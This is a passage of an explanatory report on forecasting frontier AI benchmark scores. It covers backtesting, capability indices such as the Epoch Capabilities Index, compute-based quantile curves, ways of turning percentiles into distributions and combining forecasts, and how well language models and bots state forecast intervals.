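### Testing the method on the past

Backtesting is a stricter check than measuring how closely a curve fits the whole history, which shows only that the curve can describe scores already seen. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the curve using only the scores up to that date, forecasts the score a year later and records the error. The forecaster then repeats the process with later dates.

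The worked example assumed a spread, but a forecaster can estimate it from the errors of past forecasts. If the errors of one-year forecasts on similar benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, then 0.6 is a reasonable spread to use. If the forecasts consistently missed in one direction, the forecaster should shift the median to correct for it. If well under 80% of the outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals, the intervals should be wider.

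Hindsight can easily affect a test on past scores. A forecaster who chooses a logistic curve with a ceiling of 92% because the benchmark is now known to have flattened there is using information that wasn't available at the forecast date. Corrected scores cause the same problem, since rerunning a 2025 model on a 2026 answer key gives a figure nobody could have seen in 2025. The forecasts also overlap, so there are fewer independent tests than starting dates. Three years of scores allow 24 monthly starting dates for a one-year forecast, but if the first forecast needs a year of data to fit, at most two of the forecasts cover separate years.

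Published error figures are scarce, and they measure different things. Erdil and Sevilla withheld the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size. Their model had a mean absolute error of 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a baseline that assumed no improvement. The gain is substantial, but the baseline is weak because a new record is always an improvement. The test is also easier than a true backtest, because the model could learn from later results on other benchmarks and did not have to predict when the record would be broken.

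In his 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen extrapolated benchmark scores from training compute instead of dates. He found that an average over many tasks was much easier to predict than the score on a single task. Prediction errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a broad benchmark should be easier to forecast than a narrow one.

Researchers can check a forecast published in advance against later scores, so they don't need to hide any. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* used release dates to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. It forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the final score for 2025 at 81%, so the forecast was about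 six points too high.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) is a newer backtest of a related problem. It predicted how well each of 19 open models would do on the next period's questions in 12 datasets of dated questions. The models stay fixed, so there are no release jumps and scores can fall. Compared with averaging all earlier periods, repeating the latest period's score cut the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and about a fifth for monthly ones. For monthly forecasts, every method that modelled the trend did better than repeating the latest score.

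Thomas and colleagues used past scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, to predict the next month's score. A twelve-month-old score gave more than twice the error of a one-month-old score. Frontier forecasters can borrow the practice of comparing every curve with a forecast of no change. For a frontier score, that forecast can never be too high, and a curve that is no more accurate has no forecasting value.

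Few benchmarks will ever have a history long enough for a convincing backtest because, as Ho and colleagues observe, most saturate within years or even months of release. This is a major reason to pool many benchmarks into a single index of capability and forecast from that.

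## Can a capability index or training compute predict the score?

A capability index pools results from many benchmarks into one number with no upper limit. Forecasters first extrapolate the index to the date in question, usually with a straight line, and then convert the result into a score on the benchmark they care about. The extrapolation can draw on years of results even if the benchmark is only a few months old. The conversion keeps the forecast from exceeding 100%, because the conversion curve flattens near that limit.

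### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The S-curve that Ho and colleagues use to explain the shape of scores is also a way to build an index. Written for a particular model m and benchmark b, it is:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Each model has a single capability, C_m, across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has a single difficulty, D_b, and slope, α_b, across all models. This lets a statistician compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts A and C on the same scale.

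Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer because such models do little to link the tests together. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, 253 free numbers in all, by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

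The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if you add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to grow steadily. Among models that set a new high when they came out, capability still rose steadily, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. The forecast corresponds to tasks of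 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The growth rate doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on ones they don't, but the difference is equivalent to less than three months of progress and isn't statistically significant.

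This does not show that the trend will continue. A line fitted to the models available at the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues picked that date because it was close to the worst possible one for the method. A search of the full data for a change in the growth rate found one in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The same search also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so the result is suggestive at best.

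The conversion back to scores adds its own error. The mean squared error of the fit is 0.0098, so a typical prediction for one model on one benchmark misses by about 10 percentage points.

### From an index value to a score

In October 2025 Epoch AI turned this work into a public measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI's report on 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). In the same report, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, says his company uses the approach on its internal models and is trying to extend it to forecasting dangerous capabilities.

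Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving GPT-5 a value of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130, according to its *FAQ*. A gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and at launch a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI notes that the index, like a chess rating, has no maximum. Ho's growth rate of 0.55 units a year converts to between 13 and 16 ECI points a year, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses.

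Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who was on Epoch AI's board, used the index to predict scores for the end of 2026. The highest ECI at the time was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the record had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra's median forecast was 169. Cotra estimated that an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1-3, the main part of the benchmark, which excludes its hardest tier. Cotra then lowered the forecast to "maybe 80%" because progress will probably slow as the benchmark approaches saturation.

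That last adjustment is questionable because an S-curve already flattens near the top. A forecaster who converts with one and then subtracts more for saturation counts the slowdown twice. Errors in the benchmark would have been a better reason to go below 85%, because Ho's curve always tops out at 100% and Epoch AI had not yet corrected FrontierMath.

Cotra gave no range for either number, but the method can produce one. Suppose that the record of 40.7% at the end of 2025 corresponds to an ECI of 154, and 85% to an ECI of 169. The logit of the score then rises from −0.38 to 1.73, or 0.14 per ECI point. Suppose also that the forecast for the index is a normal distribution with a mean of 169 and a standard deviation of 4 points. Its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 164, 169 and 174. Because a higher index always means a higher score, each percentile of the index converts to the same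 percentile of the score, which gives 73%, 85% and 92%.

This range leaves out any error in the conversion. An error of 10 percentage points in the middle of the curve is about 0.4 logits. If the conversion error is independent of the error in the index, the combined standard deviation is √((4 × 0.14)² + 0.4²), or 0.69 logits, and the 80% interval widens to 70–93%.

A change in the pace of progress can cause a larger error than either. Extending Ho's slower rate for a year past the apparent break in April 2024 would have underestimated capability by 0.34 units. That is 8 to 10 ECI points, or more than one logit at the rate above, enough to produce a forecast of 50% when the true score is 75%.

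Epoch AI also estimates how uncertain each model's index value is. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, each score follows a beta distribution centred on the S-curve. As in the model of Cai and colleagues, the scatter narrows towards 0% and 100%. At a score of 90% it is 0.6 times as wide as at 50%. Epoch AI draws many plausible sets of capabilities and difficulties and rescales each one so that the two anchor models land exactly on 130 and 150. This makes the two anchors exact by construction, so the interval for any other model shows how uncertain its distance from the anchors is. These intervals cover only models that already exist, so a forecaster still has to add the uncertainty about next year's growth.

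### A two-step forecast for early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Govind Pimpale and three colleagues tested whether predicting a benchmark score through a capability index works better than predicting it directly. They started from either a model's release date or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They then predicted the score directly, through the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, or through PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

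They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Averaged over six benchmarks, the errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
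| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Compared with a forecast based on the date, using a capability index cut the error by a quarter to a third. But some test windows lasted only two months, and each included few frontier models, so the table is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

PC-1 did best, but it requires a model's results on a set of benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their real forecast because nearly every public frontier model has a rating. They fitted a straight line to the frontier ratings over time, then used all the models they had to fit an S-curve from rating to score.

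Pimpale and colleagues also had to decide how much help the models would get. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent program, which lets a model run commands and edit files, and 62.2% with the best public program known to use it. The same Elo rating can therefore correspond to scores about 29 points apart. They made a low forecast from their own runs with the simple program and a high one that added the best results on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's runs, in which METR had made little effort to get the models' best performance, and they set the ceiling at 1.67, below Epoch AI's 1.82.

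| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Best score counted for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) |

The Cybench result is 32 tasks out of 39 because Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks, as Cotra notes. The high forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified but 16 points too low on Cybench, and the RE-Bench forecast was 0.4 too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious. They made no allowance for models that use more computation while answering, and few people had yet tried hard to raise scores on Cybench.

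All three forecasts use the same line for Elo. If only that line had been wrong, all three would have missed in the same direction. They didn't, so at least part of the error came from converting Elo into scores.

The paper gives intervals, from 10,000 bootstrap samples, for the date on which the record would reach a fixed score, but no interval for the score in January 2026. On the high forecast, the record on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. These dates can be converted into quantiles of the score. Because a record never falls, the chance that it reaches 90% by October 2025 is also the chance that it is at least 90% in that month. The interval puts that chance at about 2.5%, so the 0.975 quantile for October 2025 is about 90%. By repeating the calculation for other scores, a forecaster could build the whole CDF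 for one date.

For RE-Bench, the central forecast date for reaching the human-expert level of 1 was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best systems reached that level about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but the interval was almost eight years wide and would have contained most other outcomes too.

### What a given amount of compute can achieve

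Developers often tune one base model in dozens of ways. The tuned versions share the base model's pre-training compute, but their scores vary widely. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high the scores reach at each level of compute. They combined about 5,000 existing model evaluations with their own tests of about 2,400 open models, on six benchmarks.

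Fitting an ordinary curve would give the average score at each level. Zhang and colleagues instead used quantile regression to estimate the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with that compute fall at or below. Their curve is a bounded sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The fit keeps both the floor and the ceiling between 0 and 1 and keeps β at or above zero, so the curve stays within the possible range and never slopes down.

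The pinball loss makes the curve settle at the right height. If u is a model's actual score minus the curve, the loss is 0.98u when the model lies above the curve and 0.02 times the distance when it lies below. Raising the curve slightly then saves 0.98 for every model above it and costs 0.02 for every model below it. The two effects cancel when exactly 2% of the models lie above, which is the definition of the 0.98 quantile. (Forecasters can use the same loss to grade quantile forecasts.)

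The loss has a sharp corner at u = 0, which is awkward for fitting software. Zhang and colleagues rounded it off:

loss(u) = (1/κ) · ln(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)u

with τ = 0.98 and κ = 50. When a model is more than a few percentage points from the curve, this is almost the same as the original loss.

They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. The test compares the intended 98% with the share of new models that actually fall below the curve, separately for low, medium and high compute. Averaged over the six benchmarks and three pairs of periods, the gap was:

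| Type of curve | Calibration error in the next period |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2.2% |
| Flexible rising curve (I-spline) | 2.4% |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 2.8% |
| One constant that ignores compute | 3.6% |

Knowing the compute clearly helps, and the simple sigmoid did slightly better than the more flexible curve. But an average coverage error of 2.2 points is large when only 2% of models should score above the curve. Coverage can't pass 100%, so it can exceed its 98% target by at most two points. For the error to average 2.2, more than 4% of new models must score above the curve in some places, over twice the intended share.

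Coverage stayed within two points of the target from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and two sets of reasoning problems, BBH and MuSR. The main exception was the hardest problems in MATH, where the top of the range kept rising and later models beat the earlier curve too often. Instruction following also drifted, but less.

In a separate fit by model size and date, models with 13 billion parameters had an estimated 0.98 quantile on those MATH problems that rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Size differs from compute because developers can train a small model for longer, but a curve based on size alone would not have predicted the mathematics scores.

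At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated 98th percentile of scores on the hard MATH problems is 54%. This means that about 98% of models like those in the data, trained with that much compute, score 54% or less. The estimate describes the spread across models at a given level of compute, so it doesn't imply a 98% chance that the record on some future date will be 54% or less. To forecast that record, a forecaster would also need a distribution for the compute of the leading models on that date, an allowance for drift, and an idea of how many models people will have tested.

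The number of models matters because a frontier score is a maximum. Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating maxima, partly because one odd result can set them. In their example, a tuned version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hard MATH problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. Such a model barely changes a high quantile, but its score could be the answer to a question about the best score.

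### Simulating an interval for an untested model

Cai and colleagues do produce intervals for individual predictions, but for the narrower task of predicting a large model's score from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the results of smaller models in the same family. Their data cover 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They represent each model by several latent skills, which are not observed directly. Each skill is the sum of a family effect and an effect of size and amount of training data. The family effect captures what models in a family share, such as architecture and data quality.

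To build a 95% interval, their program repeats three random draws many times:

1. It draws the general parameters, such as how strongly size affects each skill, from a distribution that reflects how precisely the data determine them.
2. It draws the family's effect from the values that fit its smaller members' results.
3. It puts both into the model and draws a score from the resulting beta distribution.

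The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated scores. A curve's usual confidence band includes only the first kind of uncertainty. The third draw matters most here, because the interval's width comes mainly from the scatter of individual scores around their expected values and much less from error in the parameters.

Cai and colleagues withheld larger models such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide because scores on these two benchmarks don't rise cleanly with size. The result is encouraging for predicting the next model in a known family. For a frontier score a year away, however, nobody knows the size, training data or family of the model that will hold the record. A forecaster could simulate these unknowns too, drawing the effect of a new family from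 the spread across all families. The interval would be much wider, and the published test didn't measure the accuracy of such a forecast.

### One ability or several?

An index with a single number per model works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is true to a large extent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Part of this correlation may just reflect time. If newer models are better at both coding and geography, the two will correlate across several years of models even if neither skill helps with the other.

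Other methods find more than one ability. Cai and colleagues compared versions of their model with one to twelve skills and chose four, which they linked to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that three components explain about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first clearly rises with compute. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data as theirs. Its second component was "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

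Differences between a model's actual and predicted scores matter more when forecasting records than typical scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The record on a coding benchmark is likely to belong to a system unusually good at coding. Converting the highest ECI into a score gives the expected result for the best all-round model, which will often be lower than the record. Ho and colleagues' data also leave out systems built around one benchmark, whose results may still count in a forecasting question. A forecaster can correct for this by measuring how far past records were above the curve and adding that gap to the predicted score. If the gap is large or erratic, it may be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores, as Ho and colleagues suggest.

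Adding more abilities to the index can make its forecasts vary between runs. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four abilities and projects when AI will pass various levels of human performance. Four of its ten runs reached a different solution from the rest, which moved the projected dates by a few months to years.

### Moving difficulty and unknown compute

The conversion also assumes that a benchmark's difficulty is known and constant. When every model scores close to zero, forecasters can't tell from the scores whether the benchmark is hard or almost impossible. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, so scores predicted from those estimates would tend to be too low. This is a problem because forecasters most need an index for new benchmarks with few scores.

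Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *BRIDGE*, which uses a similar model of individual tasks. They dropped every Cybench task that no model had solved, because they could not estimate its difficulty reliably. They also found that, on METR's tasks, difficulty for models rose linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs (R² = 0.81), with each additional unit of difficulty corresponding to about 2.26 times as much human time. Human times might therefore give a rough first estimate of a benchmark's difficulty before any model has made progress on it.

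Revising a benchmark changes its difficulty. Cotra's 85% predates the corrected version of FrontierMath, which needs a new curve. ECI can change too, because the method estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so new benchmarks can shift the values of old models. In July 2026 Epoch AI announced that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into the index. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 doesn't determine how far above them a score of 169 should lie, and Epoch AI says it may revisit even those two values. One commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023, so nobody has seen how it behaves when most of its benchmarks saturate. A forecast of ECI, like a forecast of a benchmark score, should specify which version counts.

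Developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models. Even when compute is known, its relationship to scores changes over time, because newer models need less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has been falling about sixfold a year, although their results for different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. On the central estimate, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute, which is more than half of the observed growth of 0.55 units a year.

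The score also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Total compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it is trained on. In Cai and colleagues' estimates, mathematical skill depends more on the amount of text and common sense more on size, so two models with equal compute can have quite different scores. Anyone who forecasts a score from compute has to predict how much the leading developers will use, how they will divide it and how much more efficient their methods will become. A forecaster who starts from the release date doesn't have to predict these separately, but has to assume that together they will keep raising capability at the same pace.

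## How do people and language models produce quantiles, and how are they combined?

Statistical methods calculate quantiles. People and language models that forecast by judgement usually state a few percentiles or shape a curve on a screen, and software fills in the rest. How the software does this, the design of the screen and the method of combining several forecasts can all change the published quantiles, even if the forecasters' beliefs about AI stay the same.

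### From a few numbers to a curve

Metaculus represents every numeric forecast as a CDF of 201 values spread across the question's range. On a linear scale from 0 to 100, that is one value for every half point. Metaculus lets people mix up to five bell-shaped curves, each with its own weight. This suits frontier scores because a forecaster can put a narrow curve just above the current record, in case no important model comes out, and a wide one higher up, in case one does. A single bell curve would put too much probability in the gap between them.

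Bots, which are programs that forecast automatically, usually get percentiles from a language model. A test in Metaculus' published bot code uses the 10th, 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 90th. Metaculus' instructions for programmers then describe how to turn percentiles into a CDF:

1. Look up the range and whether each end is closed or open. A CDF must start at 0 if the lower end is closed and finish at 1 if the upper end is closed. At an open end, the forecaster must leave at least 0.1% for scores beyond the range.
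2. Mark the stated percentiles on the range.
3. Join them with straight lines and read off the 201 values.
4. Mix in a small amount of probability spread evenly over the whole range, so that the curve always rises.

The invented forecast from the start of this report had 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of 62, 70, 78, 85 and 91. On a closed range from 0 to 100, joining these points with straight lines gives a CDF of 51.8% at a score of 78.5. Giving the even component a weight of 1% changes this to 0.99 × 51.8% + 0.01 × 78.5%, or 52.1%.

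Metaculus also limits the steps between neighbouring values. Each step must be at least 0.00005, which adds up to 1% over 200 steps, so forecasters can't completely rule out any part of the range. Each step can be at most 0.2, so a forecaster who thinks the record has a 50% chance of staying the same can't put all of that probability on one score, and has to spread it over at least three steps, or 1.5 points.

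Mistakes in converting percentiles to a probability distribution can spoil a good forecast. On a Metaculus question about how many countries had joined a treaty, the obvious answer was 12. When all six percentiles were 12, the bot code put the probability on 11. The same off-by-one error on Cybench, which has 40 tasks, would shift a forecast by 2.5 percentage points.

### The tails matter more than the middle

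Different ways of joining the stated percentiles give nearly the same probabilities. In the invented forecast, straight lines give a 57.1% chance of a score of 80 or less. PCHIP, which draws a smooth curve that passes through the same points and never slopes down, gives 57.2%. Jan Flatley-Feldman's nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, uses PCHIP. The density depends somewhat more on the method. At a score of 85, it drops abruptly from 3.6% to 2.5% per point with straight lines, while with PCHIP it is 2.9% and has no jump.

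Beyond the outermost percentiles, the forecaster has given the software almost nothing to go on. The top 10% of the invented forecast lies somewhere above 91, and the chance of a score above 95 depends on the rule for the tail:

| Rule for the upper tail | Chance of a score above 95 |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 91 to 100 | 5.6% |
| Exponential tail with the slope of the last segment | 3.7% |
| Straight line with the slope of the last segment | 0% |

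The exponential tail also puts about 1% above 100, which the programmer then has to move somewhere else.

The error can be larger in the lower tail. Suppose the record is already 60. A program that draws a straight line from 0 to the 10th percentile, 62, puts 9.7% of the probability on scores below 60, even though a frontier score can't fall below the record. If the forecaster also enters 0% at 60, the whole 10% falls between 60 and 62, and the density there rises about 31-fold, from 0.16% to 5% per point. Anyone using such a program to forecast a frontier score should therefore enter the current record as well as the percentiles.

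Bot makers have noticed some of these problems. The *metaculus-bot* developers list "tail spreading" among their improvements for numeric questions. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, builds its CDFs from percentiles and spikes, according to its developer. A spike is a natural way to represent the chance that no new record appears.

### When the interface limits the width

Some software limits how much uncertainty forecasters can express. In the 2021 Hypermind contest, the interface capped the standard deviation on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, noticed how low the cap was while forecasting MMLU. The June 2022 score then fell outside Lifland's 90% interval. Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that the interval would have included the score without the cap, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

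The cap doesn't explain the larger miss on MATH, because the interface allowed a wider forecast than the one Lifland made. With a mixture of curves like the one on Metaculus, Lifland would probably have given more weight to high scores, but was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above the 95th percentile. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, predicted MATH scores in software that didn't limit the shape of the curve. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

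A cap narrows everyone's forecast in the same way, so averaging the forecasts doesn't remove the error. A published record of forecasts should therefore describe the interface and its limits.

### Three ways to combine forecasts

Suppose Ann and Ben are forecasting the same score. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, but Ann's is centred on 60 and Ben's on 80. They disagree so strongly that their 80% intervals, 53.6 to 66.4 for Ann and 73.6 to 86.4 for Ben, don't overlap.

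An organiser could take the median of Ann's and Ben's medians, which is 70, but this gives no range. The organiser could instead average their quantiles, taking the mean of the two 10th percentiles, then of the two 50th percentiles, and so on. The organiser could also mix their distributions by averaging the probabilities they give to each range of scores.

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of 67 to 73 |
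|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of medians | – | 70 | – | – |
| Averaging quantiles | 63.6 | 70 | 76.4 | 45% |
| Mixing distributions | 55.8 | 70 | 84.2 | 8% |

All three give a median of 70, but averaging quantiles makes the scores around 70 the most likely ones, even though Ann and Ben both consider them unlikely. Mixing keeps both of their views and gives an interval more than twice as wide. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the centres:

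25 + 100 = 125

That is a standard deviation of 11.2, compared with 5 for averaging quantiles. If Ann and Ben had made the same forecast, the two methods would give the same result.

Mixing makes sense if Ann and Ben have different theories, one of which is probably right. For example, they may disagree about whether a new kind of model will come out in time. Averaging quantiles makes more sense if both are making noisy estimates of the same trend, because their errors then partly cancel. If forecasts disagree but are each well calibrated, their mixture is too wide. The extra width can help when the individual forecasts are too narrow, as language models' usually are.

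An organiser can also draw a median curve, which takes the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each score. Suppose Cara joins and makes the same forecast as Ann. The median curve is then the same as Ann's, and it gives a 0.1% chance of a score above 75. That chance is 5% if the organiser averages quantiles and 28% if the organiser mixes the forecasts. The median limits the effect of one careless forecaster, but it also removes the view of a minority that expects a jump.

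### What the main projects use

Epoch AI reports the median forecast for each benchmark in its analysis of the 2025 AI Digest survey. Binksmith and colleagues note that all questions were optional. The medians for two benchmarks may therefore come from partly different groups of people.

For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise reports the median expert's forecast, such as 14% for the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark. Murphy and colleagues also estimate pooled distributions, which combine the experts' answers into one curve. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variance in the panel's forecasts. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, averaging their quantiles therefore gives intervals about 30% narrower than mixing their distributions does.

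Metaculus combines forecasts by mixing their distributions. According to its report on the spring tournament, it forms teams' numeric forecasts this way. Mixing is also the default for the Community Prediction, the site's public group forecast, which gives recent forecasts more weight. However, Metaculus' help page on scores describes the Community Prediction as a time-weighted median, so anyone who reuses old Community Predictions should check which method produced them.

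The weights can matter a lot on a question with few forecasters. Metaculus has used a formula that orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With ten forecasters, the newest has 20% of the total weight and the oldest about 2%. Metaculus also hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, to keep early forecasts from anchoring later ones.

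Surveys about when AI will reach human level raise the same problem. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* takes the median of individual experts' CDFs, although its author has doubts about that choice. The shaded band on its graph covers the middle half of those curves, so it shows how much the experts disagree rather than a 50% credible interval.

### How well language models state intervals

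A language model can produce percentiles for any question in seconds, but its intervals tend to be too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025. For each question, they had to give a median and the lower and upper limits of a 90% interval.

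No model's intervals contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance would move the best figure by only one or two points, so it doesn't explain the shortfall. If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 31% wider to reach 90%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so later models may have narrowed the gap.

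When Qin and Andriushchenko let GPT-5.4 choose its own confidence level instead of asking for 90% intervals, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%. More reasoning before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but made little difference to GPT-5.1's. In a test with three confidence levels, coverage fell further below the target at 95% than at 80%, so the outer percentiles need the most correction.

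Coverage also depended on the question. It was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on hard questions. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the answer was above 100,000. Benchmark percentages are never that large, so models may do better on them than the overall figures suggest. But the questions came from fields such as business, politics, transport and sport, and there is no separate figure for AI benchmarks.

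### Stronger models and the upper tail

More capable models do not always give better quantiles. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026, *Is Capability a Liability?*) asked language models for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities that grow fast and may then collapse. They joined each set of percentiles with straight lines to form a CDF, scored the whole CDF against the outcome and compared the scores with the models' Epoch Capabilities Index values.

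Some of the quantities came from a computer strategy game in which AI players build rival empires. Across 28 models, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.67 at the shortest lead time and −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) at the longest. The stronger models followed the growth so far and set much higher 90th percentiles than the weaker models, but their 10th percentiles were about the same. When that growth did not continue, their 90th percentiles were far above the outcome.

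To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them. They gave the models only the rising part. Stronger models again made worse forecasts (correlation −0.62). When growth was linear but the drop was the same, stronger models made better forecasts (+0.61), so the drop alone doesn't produce the effect.

The pattern also appeared in real data, including 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962. Stronger models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation. Its forecasts still followed the trend, and its medians were about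 seven million times too high.

Early benchmark scores also grow almost exponentially before slowing, so a model that extrapolates the early growth too far could put its upper percentiles too high. But a frontier score can't collapse or pass its ceiling. Two of the six kinds of question about the strategy game were similar, since the number of technologies a player has discovered can only rise and the overall score has a limit. Stronger models made better forecasts on both, even at the longest lead time. Two kinds of question from one game are weak evidence, but they suggest that the problem may not affect benchmark forecasts.

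This fault may not show up in answers to yes-or-no questions. In the strategy game, stronger models did better on questions about whether a quantity would pass a given level (+0.45), but their full distributions were worse. A good record on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't show that a model's 90th percentiles are sound.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

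| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), but this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

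The bot team was ahead by 3.47 points on the 21 numeric questions in spring, after trailing by 23.2 points on numeric questions a year earlier. Numeric questions are the most similar to a benchmark forecast, but Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few.

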